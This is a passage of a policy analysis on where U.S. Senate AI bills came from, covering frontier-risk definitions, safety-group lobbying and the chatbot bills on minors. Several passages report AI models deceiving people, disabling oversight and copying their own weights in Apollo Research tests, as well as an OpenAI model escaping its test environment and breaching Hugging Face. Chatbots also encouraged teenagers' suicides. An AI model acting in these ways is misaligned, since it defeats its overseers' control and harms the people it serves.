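CAIP supported the bill that the senators apparently used as their model. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, its director called Romney's bill the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI. Romney and three colleagues had earlier released a framework on extreme AI risks. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, described it as the first framework in Congress to deal only with those risks.

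### Terms from executive orders and from research

The compute threshold also has a precedent in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), and eight months later a Republican senator put the same number in a bill. The threshold is therefore weak evidence of a link to effective altruism, and any political association it has is with Biden.

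Biden's order also covered models that could evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." It applied even to a model that did not yet have a dangerous ability if someone could easily modify it to have one. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a national security think tank, explained why (2023): companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can cheaply retrain the models to comply.

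Successive bills have reused that clause. Manchin's bill applied to models that exhibit, "or could be easily modified to exhibit," dangerous abilities. Hawley and Blumenthal used almost the same words to define superintelligence. In 2026 Sanders and Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, used them again in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a proposal to prohibit superintelligence. Congressional staff clearly copy from earlier texts, so a phrase that began in safety research could reach a bill without any contact between the researchers and the sponsor.

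Governments also commonly used the term "loss of control." Conservative and Labour governments in Britain have both acknowledged the risk, and the House of Lords Library quotes a minister as saying that many experts take it seriously. A Senate aide could have picked up the term from official documents.

"Scheming" is more revealing, because the bill's definition repeats a phrase from AI safety research almost word for word. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did much to popularize the term with his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), where it meant an AI behaving well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. The senators' definition is closer to one from Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave several leading models a goal and put them in situations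 where deceiving people would help them reach it. Some models tried to disable oversight mechanisms, and some tried to copy what appeared to be their own weights to another server. The paper describes scheming as AI agents pursuing the wrong goals while "hiding their true capabilities and objectives," and the bill's definition includes an AI system's "hiding its true capabilities and objectives."

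Two people are unlikely to have come up with that phrase independently, so whoever drafted the clause had probably read the paper or something that quoted it. The shared wording does not show whether an advocate, a witness or a curious aide brought the phrase to the senators, but it is stronger evidence of a link between the bill and the research than any other term in the bill.

The overlap is looser for the dangers that the 360-day plan must analyze, which include weaponization, self-replication and automated AI development. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organizations, had proposed testing models for much the same things, though it called self-replication "self-proliferation." By 2025 AI companies were running such tests, so the senators could have taken the list from the industry as easily as from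 its critics.

"Superintelligence" is the least useful term for tracing influence. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made it famous with his 2014 book of that name. He used it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. But Meta was using the term too, having named its AI division Superintelligence Labs a few months before the bill appeared. The senators' definition is also less demanding than Bostrom's. An AI could qualify by matching people across most tasks if it could also work independently for long periods and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

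Much of the bill is unrelated to AI safety research. An adverse incident can involve weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, a threat to critical infrastructure, or "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets." For some of these terms, the drafters cited existing federal laws and regulations, and their definition of AI closely follows one already in the U.S. Code. The sponsors also stressed labor markets and civil liberties in public. These concerns look like the senators' own contribution, and they give a populist a reason to support the program even if he thinks superintelligence will never arrive.

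### Praise and objections

The researcher who assessed the bill for MIRI in November 2025 wrote that "overall, it looks great to me." The researcher liked that the government would learn about the most advanced systems before their release, and that testing would focus on the failures most likely to cause a catastrophe. The researcher also liked the precedent for imposing costs on AI development, "even small ones." The minimum fine would be small for a company with revenue of $10 billion a quarter.

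The assessment also found gaps in the bill. Developers would not have to disclose anything before they start training a system or using it internally, although a superintelligent system could be dangerous before any customer used it. The bill also does not require a plan for superintelligence built in other countries. The researcher wanted the 360-day plan to cover international agreements and ways to verify them.

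The gap on internal use is a little narrower than this suggests, because the secretary could request material from any covered developer, including one that had trained a system but not yet released it. But the secretary would first have to know that the system existed, and the bill doesn't require the developer to report it. It is less clear whether the bill covers a system still in training. Someone who has only taken steps to begin a training run can count as a developer, but the bill covers a system only if it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could argue that a partly trained model is not covered until it passes that number.

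Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, was also pleased. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that if Silicon Valley is right about what it is building, Congress needs to get serious about oversight (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). The argument is shrewd for a group worried about the doomer label, because it relies on the companies' predictions rather than the advocates' own.

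The libertarian objection in Reason about the burden on developers is hard to assess, because the burden depends on how much the secretary requests and how long the tests take, and the senators settled neither.

Trade secrets are a more specific problem, because the secretary could demand the weights of every leading American model. Romney's bill would have required procedures to protect proprietary information, and Trump's 2026 order also provides for confidentiality and cybersecurity. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make some of the testing classified but includes no comparable protection. A spy who got into the program might find several companies' most valuable secrets in one place. Safety advocates have as much reason to worry about this as the companies do, because the theft of a dangerous model's weights would put it beyond anyone's control.

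Daniel Ho of Stanford raised a different concern, about pre-release testing in general. According to Biometric Update, he said it is "important, but it is not enough," and that developers should also report problems that occur after release. The frontier bill has no standing system for such reports. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to European regulators, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The frontier bill would have required OpenAI to tell the Energy Department only if the secretary asked.

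### Whether ordinary errors count as loss of control

A developer could also object that the bill's definition of loss of control covers almost any mistake. The senators listed seven kinds of behavior, any one of which counts as loss of control. The first is acting contrary to the instructions or programming of the system's designers or operators. A chatbot that answers in 130 words when its operator told it to use 100 fits that description. A coding assistant that edits a file outside its assigned folder fits another, because it has operated "beyond the scope intended." Only the last item, on unpredictable behavior, mentions harm to humanity. A lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" in that item implies harm in the other six, but this is not the most natural reading.

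The objection is correct about the wording, but it matters less for companies than it might seem. The fines apply to developers who refuse to participate or who deploy without complying, so a developer would not be fined $1 million because its chatbot wrote 30 words too many.

The department's statisticians would have more trouble, because they are supposed to estimate the likelihood of an adverse incident for each system, and every loss-of-control scenario counts as one. If a very reliable model disobeys an instruction once in 1,000 requests, and these failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 requests is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Every model on the market would get nearly the same score, whether its typical failure was an overlong answer or an attempt to avoid shutdown. Congress could mistake ordinary software for an emergency if officials passed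 on those figures without explanation.

Other lawmakers have avoided this by setting damage thresholds. California's 2025 law covers a model that evades its developer's control only if a single incident could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). A 2026 House bill would let officials slow or shut down a model after ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or if the model tried to conceal its abilities or evade shutdown, according to FindLaw.

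Damage thresholds suit a law that imposes penalties or shuts systems down better than they suit a testing program, which is meant to detect dangerous behavior before it does much harm. The Hugging Face break-in would meet several of the senators' criteria, and officials would certainly want to know about it even if the damage were far less than $1 billion. The department could solve most of this problem without a change to the bill if it graded incidents by severity and reported each grade separately.

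The breadth of the definition is also a clue to who wrote it. Safety researchers usually reserve "loss of control" for cases in which people cannot reliably correct or stop the system. The senators listed subverting oversight or shutdown as one of seven items and did not require it for the other six. The drafters seem to have known the research on scheming, but a specialist would probably have objected to this definition, so a safety researcher is less likely to have had final say over the text.

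## Where Hawley and Blumenthal got their ideas about frontier risk

No public record seems to name the person who wrote the frontier bill. The evidence is indirect and comes from the senators' staffing, hearings and earlier proposals, and from later lobbying for the bill. Two years before introducing it, both senators had heard AI safety researchers warn about loss of control. Blumenthal's office also had a staff connection to an organization with EA funding, but nobody has reported one for Hawley's. This evidence doesn't show that a safety group wrote any of the text.

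### The fellow in Blumenthal's office

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Blumenthal's office had an AI fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in government. The fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

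A month before the article appeared, Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with that plan, only that the senator "makes his own, independent decisions on policy." Offices have many reasons not to discuss their aides' work, but Senator Todd Young's office told Politico that its own Horizon fellow had little to do with AI policy.

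Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the program did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. However, Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said they did not need any particular worldview. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among fellows' tasks. Congressional aides ordinarily draft legislation, so a fellow could have written part of a bill without anyone planning it.

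Some people in the AI safety community have the opposite complaint about Horizon. The forum post *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* warns that Horizon people often do not prioritize existential risk, and that some fellows actively work against efforts to reduce it. The author later added that some readers had had different experiences with a minority of Horizon people. A Horizon fellowship is therefore fairly weak evidence of what someone believed, and even weaker evidence of what they wrote.

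It is also unclear whether either senator had a Horizon fellow in 2025, when the bill was written. Neither office appears in Open Philanthropy's list of the first 15 fellows. The Washington Examiner's late 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* names Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, as a host but does not mention Hawley or Blumenthal. The 2023 fellow could have stayed on, since congressional offices sometimes hire their fellows permanently, but there is no public evidence of it.

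The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The count is better evidence of how Republicans view the safety label than of where the bill came from. The split would be surprising if EA money were enough to put Republicans off. But the newspaper does not say how many of the nine arrived after Politico had publicized the EA connection, and a specialist whose salary someone else pays is tempting even if the donor is unpopular.

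### A route through Romney

Politico also reported a less noticed link that may matter more for the text. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation researcher whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, told other policy groups that he had shared a detailed AI licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because the proposal was not final.

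That September Alstott, a researcher with EA ties, testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially those involving biology. Republican Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." Romney later introduced the 2024 bill whose definitions Hawley and Blumenthal appear to have reused.

This is probably the best-documented path from effective altruism to the frontier bill, but it is indirect. By his own account, Romney was already worried, and Alstott was only one of the witnesses who added to his concern. The path also cannot explain the clauses on scheming and superintelligence, because Romney's bill had neither. Hawley's staff could have copied even the definitions from a Republican colleague's bill without knowing or caring who had testified to him.

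Alstott's request for confidentiality fits the view that advocates do better out of sight, but his public testimony five months later does not. A Senate subcommittee invited him to testify even though RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

### What the senators heard in hearings

Both senators also heard about frontier risk directly, at hearings of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal chaired it in 2023 and 2024, and Hawley was its senior Republican. In May 2023 Sam Altman told them that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In July they heard from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell talked about the danger of losing control of systems more capable than people. Amodei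 concentrated on the danger that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks.

In September 2024 the subcommittee heard from former insiders, including Helen Toner, a member of the OpenAI board that had fired Altman. She worked at a Georgetown think tank that got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, according to Politico. Amodei's company had significant links to the same funder. Bengio and Russell were well-known scientists long before most of Washington had heard of effective altruism, so a senator could cite them on the risk of extinction without defending the movement.

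The hearings are enough to explain how Hawley learned about loss of control, which weakens the idea that safety advocates had to bring it into his office quietly through an aide. But Altman's testimony makes it hard to credit any one group with the senators' ideas. Altman, the head of the leading AI company, supported licensing, as did researchers with EA ties, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners."

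Two years later, on September 30, 2026, Hawley's own Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents. Roll Call lists five witnesses, three of whom led organizations in the AI safety community: Chris Painter of METR, which measures what AI systems can do; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research; and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The other two were a law professor and an executive from a cybersecurity company. Hawley had also invited Altman, who declined.

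The frontier bill uses Apollo's definition of scheming almost word for word. Hobbhahn asked for mandatory evaluations while a system is still in development or internal use, which would address the gap MIRI's assessment had found in the bill. He also wanted companies to preserve their agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning that lets people check why a model did something.

The hearing came a year after the bill, so it cannot have been a source for it. It is better evidence of safety researchers' access to senators. A Republican chairman gave them most of the witness seats, although the minority party usually chooses some witnesses and he may not have picked all three. His fellow Republicans were less receptive. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both talked mainly about keeping up with China. Hawley argued for his liability bill by saying that an AI agent is a product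 and that a company that makes one recklessly should be responsible for the damage.

### The 2023 framework

The senators' earlier work explains much of the frontier bill. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a one-page set of proposals that Senator Blumenthal's office published in September 2023, covers nearly every subject on which Hawley later wrote an AI bill, including lawsuits, children and jobs.

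| Subject | 2023 framework | 2025 frontier bill |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | A new independent body | The Energy Department |
| Systems covered | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Before release | A license, which depends on testing and risk management | Participation in federal testing, with licensing left to a later plan |
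| Incidents | Companies report them, and the public can search a database | No standing duty to report |
| Harm to individuals | Victims can sue | Nothing |
| Jobs | The overseer monitors effects on employment | Serious damage to labor markets counts as an adverse incident |
| Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence | Not mentioned | Named as subjects for testing or planning |

The senators asked for less on most points in 2025 than in 2023. They dropped the independent agency, postponed the decision on licensing, and covered fewer systems. By common outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the bill's threshold, so the bill would have exempted the one model they had named as an example in 2023.

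In 2023 critics worried most about licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that it would entrench a few leading companies, two of which had links to Open Philanthropy. If EA-funded experts had been steering Hawley and Blumenthal, the licensing proposal those experts were promoting should have become stronger over the next two years. Instead, it became an item in a report to Congress. The senators may simply have decided that a Republican Congress would not pass a licensing law.

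The last row of the table suggests the opposite. The senators had already heard from Bengio and Russell when they wrote the framework, but they left loss of control out of it. Something between September 2023 and September 2025 made them willing to put it in a bill. Models had become much more capable, and researchers had published experiments in which some models deceived people. Either development could have persuaded an attentive aide without a lobbyist's help.

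### Lobbying and endorsements

At least one safety group lobbied on the frontier bill. The AI Policy Network, a nonprofit that wants the federal government to prepare for AI at least as capable as people, registered to lobby in April 2025, five months before the senators introduced the bill. It listed the bill among its lobbying activities in a *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed on April 20, 2026, and described one of its issues there as "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence." It listed the bill again in a *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed that July.

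One of the network's lobbyists had been Blumenthal's deputy chief of staff, and another, Chris Stewart, had been a Republican congressman from Utah. The former aide would know whom to call in Blumenthal's office, but Washington lobbying groups routinely hire people for that reason. Nothing in the reports suggests that the network helped develop the frontier bill. Both reports date from 2026, months after the bill's text became public.

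The network seems open about its worries. Starr wrote in a 2025 appeal for donations, *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, that the network's staff talk directly with policymakers about losing control of AI, while other groups talk more about current harms. Over the previous year, it had held more than two dozen private events, usually dinners, with key members of Congress, split about evenly between the parties. The man who guided its legislative strategy had co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI companies build superintelligence within a few years. He had also worked at MIRI and co-founded the Center for AI Policy, so a congressional aide who looked him up would have immediately found his connections to the safety community.

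If those dinners went as well as Starr reported, the hidden-cost reading is somewhat weaker, at least on access. But he was asking for money and had good reason to describe the reception as warm. He did not say which members came, and his appeal mentions neither Hawley nor Blumenthal. Still, when he listed what might make the network fail, he named a funding gap, corporate lobbyists and partisan polarization, but not its reputation. He said all of the roughly $629,000 it had received for lobbying in the past year came from individual donors, which doesn't show whether those donors were effective altruists.

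Other filings show that these groups don't all lobby on the same bills. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the last three months of 2025, just after the senators introduced the frontier bill. It lists the GUARD Act and Hawley's bill on AI-related layoffs, but not the frontier bill. The AI Policy Network listed the frontier bill and the layoffs bill, but not the GUARD Act. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance, is the former Republican strategist who described the right's concerns about AI as religious, so it makes sense that his group would work on the GUARD Act, which is about children. The group may also have thought the GUARD Act had a better chance of passing.

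A filing shows that a group reported lobbying Congress on a bill in a given quarter, but not which senators the group met, what it asked for, or whether it wrote anything. The lists of bills can also be unreliable. Allegiance Strategies (2025), which lobbied for the American Security Fund, an AI safety and biosecurity nonprofit, listed about twenty measures from the previous Congress in its report for the third quarter of 2025. Those measures had expired in January, and the firm had presumably carried the list over from earlier reports.

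Other lobbying filings don't identify any bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 on lobbying in one quarter of 2024 and described most of the work as "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence," but gave no bill numbers. Readers also can't work out how much a group spent on one bill, because the law requires only a quarterly total rounded to the nearest $10,000, according to ProPublica's lobbying database. One client in the database lobbied on "catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence" and listed the senators' 2023 framework. So people concerned with frontier risk were following the two senators' work from early on, though nobody can say how much they influenced it.

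Endorsements are even weaker evidence, because a group can endorse a bill it had no part in shaping. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the frontier bill as "a welcome show of bipartisan support" for rules on AI. MacKenzie's release describes the group as a public-interest nonprofit, but it does not name the group's funders or claim any part in writing the bill. The release therefore does not show whether the group has EA funding.

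The bill's supporters are also not entirely independent of one another. Urwin reported in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Stewart, the AI Policy Network's lobbyist, together created two super PACs to help candidates who favor stronger AI rules. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Carson is a Democrat and Stewart a Republican, and their partnership is probably more useful to the cause than either man's endorsement.

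### Hawley's own account

Hawley gives different reasons for his interest in AI. In April 2025, at a conference for small technology companies, he talked about Big Tech's monopolies and whether AI would be good for the middle class, according to *ICYMI* (2025) from Senator Hawley's office. That September, about three weeks before he introduced the frontier bill, he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference against transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," he said, according to extracts in *ICYMI* (2025) from Senator Hawley's office. The dangers he described there were lost jobs, harm to children and the growing power of people who were already powerful.

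AI safety has some of its roots in transhumanism, the movement Hawley was attacking. Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term "superintelligence", also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. A senator who wanted to distance himself from effective altruists could easily have brought them into a speech against transhumanism, but Hawley doesn't mention them in the published extracts or in his June 2026 Free Press essay. If he has strong feelings about effective altruism, he has not made them part of his public case about AI. The label may not trouble him, or he may never have had to think about it.

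In February 2026, five months after Hawley introduced the bill, an interviewer from Compact, a political magazine, asked him at a meeting on labor and AI to name the greatest risks. He said that others in the room "would know so much more about the technical risks" and national security, and that he was focused on working people. He put job loss first and then talked about electricity bills, water and chatbots. He called his Christian faith "pretty central" to his thinking, and said that human limits have a dignity that technology should not try to remove.

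It was natural for Hawley to talk about jobs to an audience interested in labor, but a senator with a detailed personal interest in AI scheming would probably not have passed over technical risks so quickly. His answer makes it more likely that the technical clauses came from staff, Blumenthal or someone outside, and that Hawley accepted them because they suited a bill he wanted for other reasons. His June essay fits this explanation. It praises the GUARD Act at some length but doesn't mention the frontier bill, which his office listed in the introduction.

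Hawley's ideas overlap with those of safety researchers, though the overlap is easy to exaggerate. In the essay he drew on C.S. Lewis, who argued that the conquest of nature ends in "the conquest of some men by other men." A few days earlier he had told a conservative audience that AI, left to itself, would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen," according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). Hawley fears that a few people will control AI, while safety researchers fear that nobody will. Either fear could lead someone to support federal testing of the most powerful systems, and even a clause that raises the possibility of nationalizing them. Hawley's own reasons therefore explain more of the frontier bill than they might at first seem to.

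### The letters to OpenAI

By September 2026 Hawley was raising the technical risks himself. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, he opened an investigation in early September. In his letter to Altman, which Curi obtained, he wrote that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI." He said three Anthropic researchers had put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hawley's office put "Existential Risk of AI Products" in the headline of its announcement.

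Hawley relied on warnings that were only days old. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives." CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and gave the 10% figure. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had given the outside auditors too little information, and asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue."

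This fits the low-cost reading much better than anything Hawley had said when he introduced the bill. A populist Republican was repeating a prediction of human extinction in an official letter and publicizing it. The case was still a favorable one for him, because the people he quoted worked for AI companies or had just left one, so their fears supported his argument that the companies were reckless. Citing an advocacy group's estimate would have been a harder test of the reading.

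Blumenthal came nearer to that test. In a letter dated September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a safety group that has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. He also cited safety researchers' warnings that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, would be harder to monitor. One of his questions was about "opaque recurrence," a design feature that could affect outsiders' ability to follow a model's reasoning. He or his staff had evidently been reading safety research in some detail. He wrote that the episode showed the need for mandatory independent auditing "such as would be required" by the frontier bill. (This is a little generous to the bill, which provides for outside assessors only where feasible.)

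Blumenthal signed a public letter connecting the bill to the work of a group with EA funding. OpenAI had chosen the same two groups to examine the break-in, which made them safer to cite. Nothing in the letter suggests that he saw them as an embarrassment.

### Who could have written the safety clauses

The letters show whom the senators were reading in 2026, but not who helped them in 2025. The dates narrow down the possible earlier sources a little. Apollo published its paper on scheming in December 2024, and the wording that the bill shares with it seems to have come into use only that autumn. The subcommittee held its last hearing on frontier risk in that Congress in September, so the witnesses could have given the senators the general idea, but probably not the phrase. The 2023 Horizon fellow could have supplied the phrase only by staying in the office, or in touch with it, for more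 than a year.

Someone therefore probably added the scheming clause between late 2024 and September 2025. The AI Policy Network was meeting members of Congress during those months, and its strategist knew the research well, so it is a plausible source, but no document connects it to the text. An aide who had read Apollo's paper, or a news story about it, could also have added the clause alone. The bill's loose definition of loss of control makes the aide a slightly more likely source.

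According to PYMNTS, the senators' offices prepared the launch memo that mentioned loss of control, so their staff understood what they were proposing. Beyond that, who wrote the legislation is guesswork. Senate offices usually send their ideas to the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn them into legal text, and neither the lawyers nor the aides sign it. Reporters cannot get the drafts through the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to Congress.

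## Who was behind the bills on chatbots and minors

The origins of the chatbot bills are much easier to trace than those of the frontier bill because the sponsors often discuss them, and they credit bereaved parents. On September 16, 2025, three parents told Hawley's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism what had happened to their children after the children used chatbots. Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act within two weeks, and the GUARD Act followed a month later. AI safety groups supported both bills but had only a small visible part in either campaign.

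### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14. He had been spending several hours a day with a chatbot, and in their last conversation it told him to "come home," according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chatbot imitated a character from *Game of Thrones* and ran on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, brought the first of several lawsuits by families against Character.AI and Google. The claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability, according to *Fortune* (2026). In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle, without admitting liability in the court filings.

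Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. He had been using ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion app, and his parents found the conversations on his phone after his death. His father, Matthew Raine, testified that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from seeking his parents' help and had offered to write his suicide note, according to The Public's Radio. In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) told senators that ChatGPT "spent months coaching him towards suicide." He and his wife, Maria, sued OpenAI.

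If the Character.AI settlement goes through, no jury will decide whether the company was responsible for Sewell's death. The committee marked up the GUARD Act in April 2026 without waiting for a verdict. At the markup, Hawley brought up Sewell's death and said that "it certainly should not happen for profit," K-12 Dive reported.

### The September 2025 hearing

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified with a mother who used the name Jane Doe. The other two witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's media nonprofit, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association, according to the transcript *US Senate Hearing On 'Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots'* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Jane Doe said Character.AI had advertised itself as "fun and safe" for children 12 and over. The witnesses wanted some form of mandatory safety testing for chatbots, and possibly age checks, according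 to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

*Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025), from Hawley's office, described some of the witnesses as "AI safety experts." Neither Torney's organization nor Prinstein's focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, so the office was probably using the phrase in its everyday sense. Hawley's staff did not find the term "AI safety" embarrassing, but their use of it does not show that they were comfortable with effective altruists.

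Durbin used the hearing to preview the AI LEAD Act, which would let families sue AI companies. He and Hawley had a model for it in their STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims of child sexual abuse sue the online platforms that host images of it. The Judiciary Committee had approved that bill unanimously in June 2025. According to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026), Hawley's subcommittee has also spent much of this Congress on harms to children online.

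Blumenthal gave the fullest account of the GUARD Act's origins. He told the committee that it had "directly resulted" from the work on AI that he and Hawley began in 2023 and from the hearing with the parents, according to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, from his office. He thanked three parents by name and did not mention any AI safety group. Keri Rodrigues, who heads the National Parents Union, also credited parents, saying in *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026) that the sponsors succeeded "because parents refused to shut up and go away."

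### What the GUARD Act would do

The GUARD Act would ban companies from giving anyone under 18 access to an AI companion. The committee rewrote much of the bill before reporting it to the full Senate on May 11, 2026. The table compares the original text with the amended text.

| Provision | As introduced | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an AI companion | A chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and whose design encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and that shows lasting affection, engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or keeps up a persona as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity |
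| Accounts and age checks | All chatbots | AI companions only |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Sexual content | A crime to offer a chatbot that poses a risk of drawing minors into sexual conduct | A crime to offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or gives them such material |
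| Suicide and violence | A crime to offer a chatbot that encourages suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age | A crime to offer a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, self-injury, imminent violence or homicide |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing AI companion account until its user proved that he or she was an adult. Users could do this with a government ID, or with age information from a bank, a phone's operating system or an app store if it came from verified identification, but not by just typing in a birth date. Companies would also have to recheck users' ages periodically.

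Other rules apply to every chatbot. No chatbot may claim to be human or present itself as a licensed professional, such as a therapist or doctor. The two crimes also cover every chatbot, but prosecutors would have to show that the company knew what its chatbot was doing or recklessly disregarded it. The penalty is a fine, with no prison term.

The US attorney general could seek civil penalties, also up to $250,000 per violation, from companies that break the rules on companions and disclosure. State attorneys general could only ask a court to stop the violation. The bill gives families no right to sue, and it doesn't require companies to do any testing, although the witnesses had asked for it.

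Character.AI's invented characters easily fit the amended definition of a companion. ChatGPT is a harder case. If a boy confided in it for months and it responded as a friend would, his lawyers could argue that it simulated a sustained emotional interaction. OpenAI could answer that ChatGPT is an assistant and that people will sometimes mention their feelings to any product built for conversation. The ban might have protected Sewell Setzer but not Adam Raine. The crime of inducing minors to commit suicide could apply in either case.

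### The right to sue under the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would let injured people sue, and it applies to AI systems of every kind. Hawley explained it with a comparison to a defective toy car: if one breaks and injures a child, the parents can sue the maker. The bill's text classifies AI systems as products and gives a claimant four ways to win a case against a developer. The claimant can show that:

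- the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system;
- it did not give adequate instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise about it; or
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

In each case the claimant also has to show that the failure caused the harm. The last ground is strict liability, so a developer could lose even if it had taken all possible care. In a defective-design case, the claimant would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable." A family might argue, for example, that the company could have made its chatbot end conversations about suicide and refer the user to a crisis line.

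Several provisions favor young claimants. A developer can usually argue that an obvious danger needed no warning, but the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to a minor. Claimants have four years to sue after they discover the harm and its cause, and for children that period does not start until they turn 18. Someone injured at 14 could sue until age 22. Companies could not use their terms of service to take away the right to sue or to keep cases out of court. In November 2026, Hawley and Durbin introduced another bill, this one against forced arbitration when minors are harmed online.

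The act would also cover harm from before it became law, as long as the claimant sued afterward. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warned that this could raise concerns about due process and fairness. Families harmed earlier would benefit, but the act would not cover the suit the Raines had already filed.

Under the bill, a system's design includes its "unexpected skills or behaviors" as well as its training, testing and auditing. The bill covers financial harm as well as physical harm. If an AI agent broke into a bank on its own initiative and emptied people's accounts, the account holders could in principle sue the developer. The bill therefore covers some of the accidents that safety researchers worry about, although its sponsors promoted it with stories about teenagers.

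### Who endorsed the bills

*Support for the GUARD Act* (2025), a list from Senator Josh Hawley's office dated November 19, is the best record of the bill's early supporters. It names 65 organizations and one individual. Most of them work against human trafficking, sexual exploitation or child abuse, and many are small local groups, such as the Yellowstone Human Trafficking Task Force. The list also has several national conservative organizations, including Heritage Action, the Family Research Council and Concerned Women for America's legislative arm.

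Of the 66 names on the list, only Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI belongs to the AI safety community. The Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, are not on it. They may have supported the bill later, or nobody may have asked them. But if safety groups had been a driving force in the campaign, more of them would probably be on the list.

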